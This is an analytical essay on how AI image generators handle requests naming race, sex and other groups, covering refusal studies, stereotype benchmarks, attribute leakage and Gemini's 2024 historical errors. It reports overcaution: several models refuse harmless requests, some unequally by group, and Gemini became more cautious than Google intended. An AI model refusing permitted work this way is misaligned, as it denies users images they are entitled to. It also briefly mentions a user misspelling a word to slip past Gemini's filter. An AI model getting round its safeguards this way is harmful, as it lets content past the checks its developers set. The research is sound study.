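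A system can't verify consent from a photograph, and it may not be able to determine whether the person exists. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked one OpenAI model and one Google model to make faces look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian and also gay or straight. They used 1,002 invented faces and, as a smaller check, 100 photographs of real people. The OpenAI model refused about 24% of the edits to invented faces and 21% of the edits to real ones. Google's model refused almost none of the edits to invented faces and 2.75% of the edits to real ones. Whether the person is real ought to matter most, but it made no clear difference to the OpenAI model's refusal rate. The three sample refusals printed in the paper all cite stereotypes or discrimination, and none mentions consent.

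Editing systems also change people's appearance without being asked. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three downloadable editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions each, such as depicting the person as a cleaner. None of the instructions asked for a change of ethnicity or skin colour, so a filter that looked for race words would not have flagged them. The editors lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of the results, with rates of 72% to 75% for Indian and Black faces and 44% for White faces. Two AI models did the scoring. Human raters saw less lightening on average in a sample of the pictures, so the true rates may be lower, but their scores also differed between ethnic groups.

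### A stereotype on request

OpenAI's test prompt "a stereotypical Indian person" is meant to specify who should appear in the image, but it doesn't specify how to portray them. The user may want the most recognisable portrayal, perhaps someone in a sari at a market, for a lesson on how travel brochures depict India. Someone who wants a figure to laugh at could also write the same prompt.

A system can usually draw a stereotypical image of a group without making it degrading. The word "stereotypical" also shows that the user knows the picture will be a cliché, whereas someone who asks for "an Indian person" and gets the same picture of someone in a sari may take it for a fair sample. Refusing only requests that use the word would leave the cliché in place as the default for other requests.

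A request is harder to handle when the attribute has no reliable appearance. Datta and colleagues found that both models always refused to say whether a single person in a photograph was gay, and refused at least nine times in ten to say which of two people was more likely to be gay. Yet both would usually edit a face to "look gay". Image classifiers could then tell the "gay" and "straight" versions apart 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a sample of the OpenAI pictures, the "gay" faces had wider and more open mouths. The user hadn't explicitly asked for a stereotype, but the models had little else to base the edit on.

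The same study replaced sexual orientation with a criminal record. With the team's first wording, the OpenAI model refused 79.3% of requests to make someone look Black with a criminal record and 17.3% of requests to make someone look Black without one. The gap appeared for every ethnic group and was widest for requests naming Black people. The word "Black" alone therefore can't explain most of the refusals. The images produced often had mugshot backgrounds and police placards. With a revised prompt that banned these props, and with a version about a character in a thriller, the two models complied more than 97% of the time. Classifiers still distinguished "criminal" from "innocent" faces 71% to 87% of the time.

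A novelist may well need a picture of a Black character who has been to prison. The sensible response is to draw an ordinary Black man or woman, because a criminal record doesn't show in the face. A system that did this would not need to refuse the request, and its portraits of people described as criminals would look like its portraits of people described as innocent.

### Swapping the group

The swap test, which changes only the group named in a request, can show whether that name is causing a refusal. If the system draws one picture and refuses the other, its operator should give a reason other than the group's name.

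An image system should draw both "a proud white family" and "a proud Black family". Either family could be celebrating a graduation or standing outside a new house, and nothing in either picture demeans or deceives anyone. A crude filter might wrongly block the first request because "proud" and "white" together resemble the white supremacist slogan "white pride", which is not what the user asked for. Google's Gemini drew complaints in 2024 for refusing to depict White people while accepting similar requests for other groups.

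Suppose the family in the requested picture holds a banner. "White Pride" makes the picture look like extremist propaganda, while "Black Pride" recalls a movement against exclusion and contempt. Although the composition is the same, a different response is justified because the two slogans have different histories. Swapping one group for another can show that the group makes a difference, but people have to decide whether history justifies treating the requests differently.

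A system can also be too cautious because of a stereotype's history. American racists used watermelon to mock Black people for more than a century, so a picture of a Black family eating watermelon can have an association that the same picture of a White family doesn't. But Black families eat watermelon at picnics too, and the system should draw a realistic picnic with watermelon for either family if the user asks for one. It has reason to refuse when the request adds the grotesque features or dialect captions of old racist postcards.

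A system that refused to depict either proud family would pass the swap test but fail both users, so an audit also has to count refusals of harmless requests. It also has to try each request many times, because Datta and colleagues found that the OpenAI model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with identical requests. If a system randomly refuses 25% of requests regardless of group, a single swap will produce one refusal and one success 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). A screenshot of one refusal beside one success is therefore very weak evidence that a system treats groups differently. An auditor needs roughly 300 tries per group to reliably detect a difference between refusal rates of 20% and 30%.

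### How often systems refuse, and whom

Datta and colleagues in effect ran a large swap test between December 2025 and January 2026. They gave the models eight instructions for each invented face, one for every combination of ethnicity and sexual orientation, and tried each one up to five times before counting a refusal. Of 8,016 requests per model, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused 1,896 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused five.

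The OpenAI model refused Asian and Hispanic edits more often than Black or White ones, and "gay" edits more often than "straight" ones. Its overall refusal rate ranged from 17% to 30% across three sets of source faces, so refusals depended on the photograph as well as the wording. Because every instruction mentioned sexual orientation, the study doesn't measure how often the model would refuse a change of ethnicity alone. The ethnic groups can still be compared, since the rest of the wording was constant. The differences don't fit the simple explanation that developers protect the groups with the most prominent history of caricature, because the model refused Black edits less often than Asian or Hispanic ones.

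In March 2026, the web version of Gemini still made such edits, but the web version of ChatGPT did not. An informal rerun of some of the original tests as late as August 2026 gave results similar to the first ones.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, measured refusals of harmless requests but did not compare groups. The researchers used a language model to write prompts that sound risky but aren't, then wrote a harmful counterpart for each prompt in a smaller sample. The prompts in the discrimination category involve groups of people. One early example described a Buddhist monk walking into a brick wall and leaving a chalk outline. The table gives refusal rates for that category.

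| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 1.0% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 13.0% | 23.2% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 34.5% | 58.8% |

Through the developer interface, DALL·E 3 hardly distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. In ChatGPT, it stopped far more of the harmful prompts but also refused more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Across all nine categories, the systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898). These figures overstate the refusals ordinary users encountered, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse and set FLUX to its lowest safety tolerance. The systems they tested are also now old.

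Some refusals depend on the country in the prompt. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on 280 everyday scenes, first with no country and then in 31 pairings of a language with a country or region. Even after repeated tries, DALL·E 3 blocked 152 of the 8,960 prompts (1.7%) and GPT Image 1.5 blocked 105, while Imagen 4 blocked none. DALL·E 3's refusals fell disproportionately on political scenes outside the West, so someone illustrating an article about politics in one of those countries would be refused far more often than average.

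Newer systems still have this problem. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44% of the paper's prompts about race. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that in text models, the name of a group can be enough to trigger a refusal, and gives "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" as an example of a harmless prompt.

Unequal refusal can also leave some groups with too little protection. Meta's image generator should refuse every sexualised request about a girl, but *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found some evidence that it refused such requests about Black girls less often than the same requests about White or Asian girls.

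### The objection from digital blackface

Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) describes digital blackface as a non-Black person creating a Black or brown character online to win likes and reposts or to spread disinformation. Critics of fulfilling every request that names a group can say that doing so lets anyone create such a character by typing a sentence. Platforms pay for views, so content that provokes outrage or caters to a fetish earns money. Rianna Walcott, a researcher on Black communication and technology, told Axios that the content doesn't have to be interesting or accurate, only to generate viewership.

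The face laid over Riya Ulan's was part of a wider trade. The BBC and Riddance, a publication about AI, identified 60 accounts, mostly on Instagram, that used sexualised Black avatars and linked to paid sexual content. Many avatars had exaggerated bodies, and some had skin darker than any real person's. Jeremy Carrasco of Riddance argued that AI has increased the amount of this content and removed the shame, since an avatar faces no social consequences. Houda Fonone, a Moroccan model, called the trend "erasure" because artificial images take the place of Black women's own stories. The objection is right that image generators have made such content much cheaper to produce.

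Defenders of compliance can point first to provenance labels, such as OpenAI's metadata. OpenAI now also adds an invisible watermark, though it says no single solution exists. Labels have a poor record in the cases above. The TikTok channel behind the Atlanta video marked it as AI-generated, but Duke found copies on other platforms without the disclaimer. Even a label that stays on a video may not stop people from sharing it. Axios reports that one user recognised a benefit video as fake and still urged others to share it because it suited that user's views about fraud.

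Rules on use deal with the conduct directly. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI content and bans AI content that uses a person without permission, so the accounts were already breaking its rules, but enforcement failed. Ulan reported the account several times to both platforms without success. In March 2026, after the BBC sent examples, TikTok banned 20 accounts within days. Meta said it was investigating, and nine of the Instagram accounts later seemed to have gone. TikTok's quick response to the BBC suggests that it could have acted on Ulan's reports.

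A generator can refuse degrading sexual content and stolen likenesses whatever the ethnicity of the person shown. Refusing to draw Black characters would be a poor substitute. Whether an avatar is digital blackface depends partly on who made it, and the system can't distinguish a Black woman designing her own avatar from a stranger profiting from one. If it refused to depict Black women, it would turn away people who wanted pictures of themselves, while the operators of these accounts could switch to a downloadable model such as Qwen, which complied with every request Datta and colleagues made.

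## Why explicit requests still fail

An image generator can accept a request and still draw the wrong person. Thorbecke's *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* describes two ways the tool failed when CNN tried it in April 2024. It refused a request for an interracial couple, replying that it couldn't generate the image. When CNN asked for an Asian man with a White wife, it accepted the request but drew East Asian men with East Asian women, apparently because it couldn't produce what was asked for. A company can end refusals by changing a rule, but a model's inability is harder to fix. A policy of following the attributes a user specifies doesn't help if the model keeps drawing someone else.

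### A Black doctor and a White child

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, Koen Peeters Grietens and Patricia Kingori tried to reverse the familiar image of a White doctor rescuing African children by giving Midjourney 5.1 prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". They published a commentary on the results in *The Lancet Global Health* that August. According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), an NPR report, the children were Black in essentially all of more than 350 pictures, and Alenichev estimated that the doctors were White in 22. One picture on the website of Oxford's Ethox Centre shows a White doctor helping Black children, although the prompt asked for the reverse.

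The team also asked for images of traditional African healers helping White children. Of the 152 results, 25 showed White men in beads and boldly printed clothes. One showed a Black healer holding the hands of a shirtless White child in bead necklaces, the only picture in the experiment of a Black adult tending a White child.

Midjourney readily generated Black African doctors and suffering White children when Alenichev's team asked for them separately, but it failed when they had to appear together in those roles. A filter on either phrase therefore can't explain the failure, and the model could evidently draw both kinds of people. Alenichev told NPR that this wasn't a rigorous study, but a small sample is enough to show a failure this consistent.

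NPR also reports that 148 of the 150 HIV patients pictured were Black. This number is often quoted beside the others, but it shows what the generator produces by default, because the example prompt, "HIV patient receiving care", names no skin colour. The doctor pictures, by contrast, contradicted what the user had asked for.

Other generators did no better at first. In late 2023, AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* compared Midjourney with Adobe Firefly and the Russian model Kandinsky. The prompt described a doctor from Ghana talking with a child in an Oslo cancer ward. Each system produced 16 pictures, and none showed a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. This is weaker evidence about explicit requests because the prompt gave only places of origin, and, as AlgorithmWatch points out, a doctor from Ghana need not be dark-skinned.

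Axbom (2024), in *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice*, tried one of the original prompts six times on a free version of Stable Diffusion, without success. Shortening it to "Black African doctor and white child" still produced a Black child. Adding "European" produced a White child, but the child wore the white coat and stethoscope while the Black adult wore scrubs. Adding "sick" made the child Black again. A reader got the requested pair from Firefly by describing the child as "blonde", and the same word worked in Stable Diffusion. When Axbom added "in Africa", Stable Diffusion drew a Black child with blonde hair.

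By March 2024, a determined user could get the requested image by finding the right word. This workaround was not very satisfactory, because many White children have dark hair.

### An Asian man and a White woman

In *Meta's AI image generator can't imagine an Asian man* (The Verge, 3 April 2024), Sato reports dozens of attempts to show an East Asian person with a White partner or friend, only one of which produced an accurate picture. The subheading uses the word "refused", but in the failed attempts the tool drew two people and got one of them wrong. It did slightly better with a South Asian man and a White wife, succeeding once before the same prompt produced two South Asian people.

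In every failure, as the reporters word their prompts, both people in the image had the ethnicity of the person named first, a pattern neither reporter mentions. In Sato's test, "Asian woman with Black friend" produced two Asian women, and in CNN's, a request for a Black woman with an Asian friend produced two Black women. Word order may have mattered as much as any association between the groups. The two explanations can't be separated from these reports for prompts that included a White person, because the ones that failed always named that person second.

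Rewording the prompt sometimes helped. "Asian woman with African American friend" worked where "Black friend" had not, and Thorbecke notes that a Black Jewish man with an Asian wife appeared correctly. CNN got White men with Black and Asian women after many tries. Mixed couples made up 19% of married opposite-sex American couples in 2022, according to census data, so examples for training a model should not be rare. By 10 April, the tool could draw an Asian man with a white woman but still failed on some prompts, according to NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together*.

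We can't infer from either case how often the much newer commercial systems of late 2026 would fail on the same prompts. But more recent tests of downloadable models show that naming an attribute still doesn't guarantee that the image will show it.

### Requests that contradict the default

*IMPLICIT-Bench*, which researchers at the University of Melbourne released in September 2026, compares requests that match a model's default with requests that contradict it. Each test has three prompts for the same scene. In one test, the neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field", the stereotype prompt makes the runner Black, and the anti-stereotype prompt makes the runner White. The stereotype and anti-stereotype labels come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two older collections of human-written stereotypes, and don't reflect the actual ethnicity of sprinters.

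The team turned 5,737 pairs of sentences from these collections into 4,705 candidate triplets with the help of a language model. Qwen-Image drew every prompt three times, and two vision-language models scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. The team then calculated

Δ = |*sₙ* − *sₐ*| − |*sₙ* − *sₛ*|,

where *sₙ*, *sₛ* and *sₐ* are the scores of the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype pictures. If these are 4, 5 and 1, then Δ = 3 − 1 = 2, and the positive result means that the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. The team kept a triplet if either judge gave it a positive average over the three tries, which left 1,831.

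Because of this selection, every number that follows comes from scenes with a known problem, not from a random sample of prompts. Only about a third of the candidates leaned towards the stereotype before selection. Some triplets were also kept by luck. In a random sample of the kept triplets, 87% leaned towards the stereotype on the original pictures, but only 61% did on new ones. Among rejected triplets, 9% did on new pictures.

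On the neutral prompts, 52% of Qwen-Image's pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed the anti-stereotype. The rest did not clearly show either. A second judge, GPT-5.4, labeled more pictures "neither", which lowered the two shares to 37% and 3.5%.

To measure how strong the default was, the researchers grouped the triplets by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. The table gives the share of pictures from the explicit prompts that showed the requested attribute.

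| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Qwen-Image, stereotype requested | Qwen-Image, anti-stereotype requested | Stable Diffusion 3, stereotype requested | Stable Diffusion 3, anti-stereotype requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 37.7% | 38.9% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| One or two | 80.9% | 53.3% | 76.5% | 37.2% |
| All three | 97.3% | 53.5% | 96.4% | 37.8% |

In the scenes with the strongest defaults, where Qwen-Image had drawn the stereotype three times out of three without being asked, it drew the stereotype 97% of the time when asked for it and the anti-stereotype 54% of the time when asked for that. The 97% is weak evidence that the model follows requests, because a user who asks for the stereotype would get it even if the model ignored the word specifying it.

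Anti-stereotype requests succeed almost equally often in the second and third rows. A stronger default mostly changed how they failed. With no default, 2.8% of Qwen-Image's anti-stereotype pictures showed the stereotype, and most of the other failures showed neither attribute. With the strongest default, 31% showed the stereotype. In Stable Diffusion 3, this share rose from 4% to 48%. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture the team sampled.

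The gap remained when the researchers changed the judge and the pictures. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, success rates in its own strongest-default group were 97% and 59%. The gap was 46 points with three new pictures per prompt for 300 of the triplets. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one judge or one set of images, but it is still a correlation. Grouping scenes by how often the stereotype appears also selects scenes in which the stereotype is easy to see, and its opposite may be harder to draw or recognise.

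The 54% is also not the success rate for naming an ethnicity or a sex, because only 864 of the 1,831 triplets are labeled gender or race, and some of those contrast something else. One "race" triplet compares poor Eritreans with wealthy ones, and one "gender" triplet compares wealthy gentlemen with homeless ones. Other triplets ask for traits that hardly show in a picture, such as whether a chess player is "smart" or "dumb". The team marked 151 triplets, on wealth, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, as too hard to judge reliably. Without them, the strongest-default result for the anti-stereotype rises only from 53.5% to 54.2%.

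Twelve volunteers checked 100 triplets. They recognised the association as a real stereotype in 76% of judgments and called it false in 7%. Their scores for the pictures correlated fairly well with those of the two original judges (0.76 and 0.78). The source collections are in English and mostly reflect American stereotypes, so the benchmark may miss defaults that matter elsewhere.

### What the commercial models did

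The team also gave the neutral prompts to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. GPT Image 2's pictures were the most stereotyped, averaging 3.49 on the 0 to 5 scale, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image, 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.16 for Nano Banana 2. GPT Image 2 also matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures. A model can therefore follow a prompt very accurately and still use stereotypes to fill in details the user left out. When the prompt described a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, all four models drew a White couple.

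Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral prompts, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2, so its average covers a different set of prompts and isn't strictly comparable with the others. Besides the race prompts, it declined 30% of those about religion and 19% of those about professions, including "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order." Some of the declined prompts describe a picture strangely ("Brahmin people in a general social perception"), and in Google's app the model sometimes answered with text. Awkward wording may explain some of these cases, though GPT Image 2 still produced images for such prompts.

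The researchers measured compliance with explicit prompts only on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, so their results don't show whether GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2 would draw the woman mover. GPT Image 2's accuracy on neutral prompts gives some reason to expect it to do better, but none of those prompts required it to go against a default.

### Trying to repair the default

The repair experiments all used neutral prompts on Qwen-Image. In one method, a language model rewrote the prompt. In the other, called steering, the researchers shifted the numbers that encode the prompt away from the stereotype and towards its opposite. They scored each picture as 1 − *b*/5, where *b* is its stereotype score, or as zero if it no longer showed the scene in the prompt. The unmodified model's average score, multiplied by 100, was 27.4.

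A rewriter that wasn't told which stereotype to look for lowered the overall score slightly, by 0.8 points. For example, it turned "A mover helping with relocation" into a description of a professional mover "dressed in work attire". When the team told it that the contrast was between a man and a woman, it added "regardless of gender". When the team supplied the right stereotype for every prompt, rewriting raised the score by 8.6 points and the best form of steering raised it by 9.5.

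In practice, a system would have to find the stereotype itself. A lookup in the benchmark's own list found the right entry for 40% of prompts, and the largest gain fell to 2.9 points. With the right entry removed from the list, no method helped. Another steering method cut stereotypes the most, but only 23% of its pictures matched the prompt. When scored by InternVL3, a judge from outside the project, the repairs also reduced stereotyping but did not significantly improve the combined score.

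These repairs are meant for prompts that leave information out, but a user who writes "a woman mover" has already specified the person's sex. Steering might still help by giving the word "woman" more weight, but the team didn't test it on explicit requests.

### When an attribute spreads to someone else

A request can also fail when an attribute specified for one person affects how another person looks, which is called *attribute leakage*. OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 includes an example where the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar at a concert, and specified only the man's ethnicity. When the prompt called him "Asian", the woman tended to look Asian too, but calling him "African" didn't have a similar effect on her appearance. OpenAI gives no counts, so the example shows that leakage happens and can depend on the ethnicity specified, but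 not how often it happens.

Nothing in that prompt rules out an Asian violinist. Leakage is clearly an error when the user has specified both people, as the journalists who tested Meta's tool did. Smaller details can leak too. In the Firefly picture with the blonde child, Axbom noticed blonde highlights in the Black doctor's hair.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, trace leakage to the attention step in diffusion models. Models such as FLUX divide the unfinished picture into patches. Each time the model removes some noise, every patch can take in information from all the words in the prompt and all the other patches. The patches that will become the violinist can therefore pick up "Asian" from the prompt or from the patches of the guitarist next to her.

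A model that avoids a stereotype when drawing one person can also fall back on it when drawing two. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön cite a test by Wan and Chang in which more than 74% of DALL·E 3's pictures of two contrasting people showed a gender stereotype about jobs, even where the model went against the stereotype for one person. A company that tests only "a female surgeon" may therefore overestimate how well its system would handle "a female surgeon and a male nurse".

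A word in the prompt can have a similar effect even if it doesn't name an ethnicity. The team that ran the doctor experiment also gave Midjourney the prompt "British slave trader" 100 times, and 96 of the pictures showed Black people, a result it published later in The Elephant. The likelier explanation is that the model associated "slave" with the appearance of enslaved people and gave that appearance to the trader. If it had simply learned to give White people the powerful roles, it should have drawn White traders. The same kind of association could have made "African" and "suffering" outweigh "white" in the pictures of children.

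The method that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön propose acts on each person separately. Partway through the drawing, a small added program finds the outline of each person. The system then recalculates the next step once for each of them, with a different ethnicity and sex, and applies each change only inside that person's outline:

*v* = *v*₀ + λ Σ (*vᵢ* − *v*₀) *Mᵢ*.

Here *v*₀ is the change the model would have made anyway, *vᵢ* is the change with the attributes chosen for person *i*, *Mᵢ* is that person's outline and λ sets the strength. On FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the method produced varied groups, while methods that applied one correction to the whole scene tended to make everyone alike. A user can set the target for each person, so the method could in principle keep "Asian" with the guitarist, but the experiment didn't measure that because its prompts named no ethnicity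 or sex.

Users who upload photographs face the same difficulty. *MultiBind* (2026) gives a model a reference picture of each person, a background and a prompt specifying which details belong to whom, then asks it to reconstruct a real photograph. Among other requirements, the model must not transfer one person's face or appearance to another.

### What else changes when a prompt names a group

Even when the right person appears, naming a group can change parts of the picture that the user didn't mention. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, looked for this effect in pictures without people. They asked five models for eight everyday objects, first plainly ("car") and then for nine groups ("car for women"), with 20 pictures per prompt and 8,000 in total. Cars for men were mostly sedans, while cars for women were compacts or hatchbacks. In 26.6% of the combinations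 of model, object and group, all 20 pictures had at least one feature in common, such as a rose gold color for women's laptops.

The team also measured how far each group's objects differed from objects with no stated owner, on a scale where 0 means the same mix of features and 1 means no overlap. The average difference was 0.222 for middle-aged people, 0.234 for White people, 0.284 for Black people, 0.295 for women and 0.302 for elderly people. Objects with no stated owner therefore looked most like those for middle-aged or White owners. With only 20 pictures per prompt, some difference would appear by chance, but in about three-quarters of the individual comparisons the difference was too large for chance to be a good explanation.

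"A car for women" asks for something different from "a car", so a model that ignored "for women" would also fail the user. But the model used the same design nearly every time. Adding an instruction to avoid bias made the objects for different groups more alike, but it also reduced the variety within each group, so one fixed design replaced another. Every prompt excluded people, so the study doesn't show that a car would be pink if a woman were standing beside it.

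Agrawal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers*, generated 360 pictures from prompts that named a person's ethnicity or sex, such as "Black doctor" and "female nurse". Google's image-labelling software then gave each picture the ten labels with the highest confidence scores. Black and Pacific Islander health workers got more labels such as "smile" than White ones. Women got fewer labels for formal clothing than men, and more for features such as eyelashes. American Indian workers had the highest share of fashion labels, which the team attributes to feathers and jewellery in the pictures.

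The feathers are the clearest sign that naming a group changed more than the face. The other differences could come partly from the labelling software. An earlier study that Agrawal and colleagues cite found that the software also tagged photographs of women in Congress with "smile" more often than photographs of men. Each picture could have only ten labels, so labels for eyelashes could also leave less room for labels for shirts. Agrawal and colleagues report using DALL·E 3, but they date the pictures from December 2022 to July 2023, before that model's release. The pictures must therefore come from an older version, which makes them weak evidence about current systems.

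If a user asks for "an American Indian surgeon" and the image shows someone wearing feathers, it has the requested ethnicity but doesn't show the surgeon the user asked for. A benchmark that checks only whether the named attribute appears would count this as a success.

### Equal permission and unequal control

Under a policy of compliance, users are equally free to request a male or a female mover, but Qwen-Image is likely to produce only the male one. If each attempt were independent and succeeded at the rates for the strongest defaults, a user who needed four correct pictures in a row would get them 90% of the time when the request matched the stereotype (0.973⁴) and 8% of the time when it went against the stereotype (0.535⁴). Real failures probably cluster by prompt. Some prompts will work nearly every time, while others, like the one for the woman mover, may fail however often the user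 tries.

People who want something the model doesn't draw by default have to do extra work. Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, asked Midjourney for elegant older Africans on a fashion runway and got people who looked poor and ragged. Michigan Public reports that he got the pictures he wanted only after supplying about 40 images, some edited in Photoshop.

A user who asks for a woman mover and gets a man can't easily tell whether the image model failed or a hidden rule changed the prompt. Showing the rewritten prompt would help, because it would still contain the word "woman" if only the image model had failed. A system could also check the finished picture against the attributes in the request, retry once or twice if they don't match, and then report that it couldn't draw what the user asked for. Software can check the apparent sex of one clearly visible person fairly well, but it checks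 ethnicity less reliably.

When companies test prompts that differ only in the group requested, they should check whether the image shows the person requested, as well as whether the system refuses. A system that accepts requests for both male and female movers would pass a refusal test even if it drew a man every time. Making male movers harder to get would close the gap in success rates, but users who ask for a woman would still not get one.

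## Settings that leave only one correct answer

A prompt for "George Washington crossing the Delaware" doesn't mention ethnicity or sex, but Washington's name determines both. An image that shows him as anyone but a White man is wrong unless the user has asked for different casting.

The clearest such cue is a real person's name, which fixes whatever is documented about their appearance. Naming a group whose members are known, such as the crew of Apollo 11, does the same. A rule about who can hold a role usually fixes only one attribute. The Catholic Church allows only men to become pope, so "a pope" fixes sex but not ethnicity. Such rules can also change. The Church of England has allowed women to become bishops since 2014, so "a Church of England bishop in 2026" could be a woman.

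Relying on these cues isn't stereotyping. A stereotype applies a belief about a category to someone it may not fit, such as the belief that nurses are women to a male nurse. All popes have been men, so someone who hears "pope" and pictures a man overlooks no exceptions. Drawing only men also can't amplify the proportion of men, because the base rate is already 100%.

A single real exception is enough to show that a cue doesn't fix an attribute. Some of the best-known examples of AI getting history wrong have such an exception.

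### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were posting strange pictures of historical subjects. The Washington Post (2024) described a viral post with pictures of a Founding Father, a Viking and a pope. A reporter for The Verge asked Gemini for a picture of a nineteenth-century senator, and Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people* described a user who misspelled "soldier" to get a request for a German soldier past Gemini's filters.

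| Request | People in the pictures |
|---|---|
| A Founding Father of America | A Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man |
| A pope | An Indian woman and a Black man |
| A Viking | A non-White man and a Black woman |
| A US senator from the 1800s | What appear to be three women of colour and an Asian American man |
| A German soldier in 1943 | What appear to be Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform |

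The images of the founders and the senators are plainly wrong. No woman sat in the US Senate until 1922 and no Asian American until 1959, so none of the four senators shown could have existed.

It isn't clear how often this happened. For "the Founding Fathers", The Verge's reporter got groups of almost entirely White men, and Daily Dot got several White men and one man of colour. A Washington Post reporter's requests, which included an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a gay couple, all produced White people. In *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*, Popular Science could not reproduce the results behind users' claims that the problem extended beyond historical figures.

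Gemini also refused some explicit requests. Fox Business' *Google to pause Gemini image generation* describes several tests in which a reporter asked for a picture of a White person. Gemini declined each time, on the grounds that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". When the reporter asked for a Black person, it offered pictures celebrating Black achievement, then showed figures such as Maya Angelou and Barack Obama. One user's screenshots showed it refusing to draw a White family but drawing a Black one.

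In Daily Dot's test, by contrast, Gemini refused requests for both a White person and a Black person. The reports show that Gemini refused harmless requests and, in some tests, treated groups unequally, but they don't establish a consistent rule against White people. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* judged the refusals to be a bug, not a policy.

### Google's explanation

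Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on Thursday 22 February. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) blamed two separate faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases that clearly shouldn't show one. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and had begun refusing harmless prompts.

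Gemini therefore made opposite errors, adding variety where the setting ruled it out and refusing users who had said exactly whom they wanted. Turning off the variety would have fixed the images of the founders but not the refusals. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get an accurate response, as should someone who asks for people in a particular historical context. Google's stated policy for explicit requests was close to the one OpenAI published a year later.

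Google still defended variety for prompts that leave a person's ethnicity and sex open. In a post quoted in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024), Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, contrasted historical contexts with a person walking a dog, and said Google would continue to aim for a range in the second case. According to Platformer, variety is practical because the system often has no information about who is asking or whom they expect to see, so offering several options makes it more likely that one will suit.

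Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested two possibilities to The Washington Post. Google might have added ethnic terms to prompts without showing users, turning "portrait of a chef" into "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or Gemini might have generated, say, ten pictures and shown the four whose subjects had the darkest skin. Prompt rewriting fits the evidence better. Sorting can only select from pictures already generated, and Imagen 2 is unlikely to have generated four pictures of non-White founders in ten without being prompted to. Gemini's replies also referred to "diverse" senators and a "diverse group" of revolutionaries, which suggests that the word was in the chat model's instructions or its rewritten prompts.

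About six months later, Google brought back pictures of people with a new model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying users, starting in English, and said the company had improved its test sets and adversarial testing. The new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. Read literally, that limit would rule out a photorealistic George Washington, whose appearance is well documented.

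### The cost of a blanket instruction to vary

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same kind of error in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 while Gemini's pictures of people were switched off. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about ethnicity and 156 about sex. Each pairs a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then used Wikipedia passages to label who was involved and who was in the majority. People checked only 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct, although the paper calls the cases meticulously fact-checked.

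The team asked each model for the faces of representative participants, first plainly and then with an added instruction to vary them. Software sorted the faces into seven ethnic groups and two sexes. Four measures compared the picture with the record:

- whether the most common group in the picture was the right one
- whether the picture showed the groups that took part and left out the others
- a stricter version of the same comparison, which balances groups wrongly added against groups wrongly left out
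- how many more groups the picture showed than the record did

The table gives DALL·E 3's ethnicity results for one of the two instructions the team tried. The last column is the fourth measure converted into an average number of groups.

| Prompt | Majority group correct | Groups present correct | Extra groups shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Instruction to vary | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
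| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
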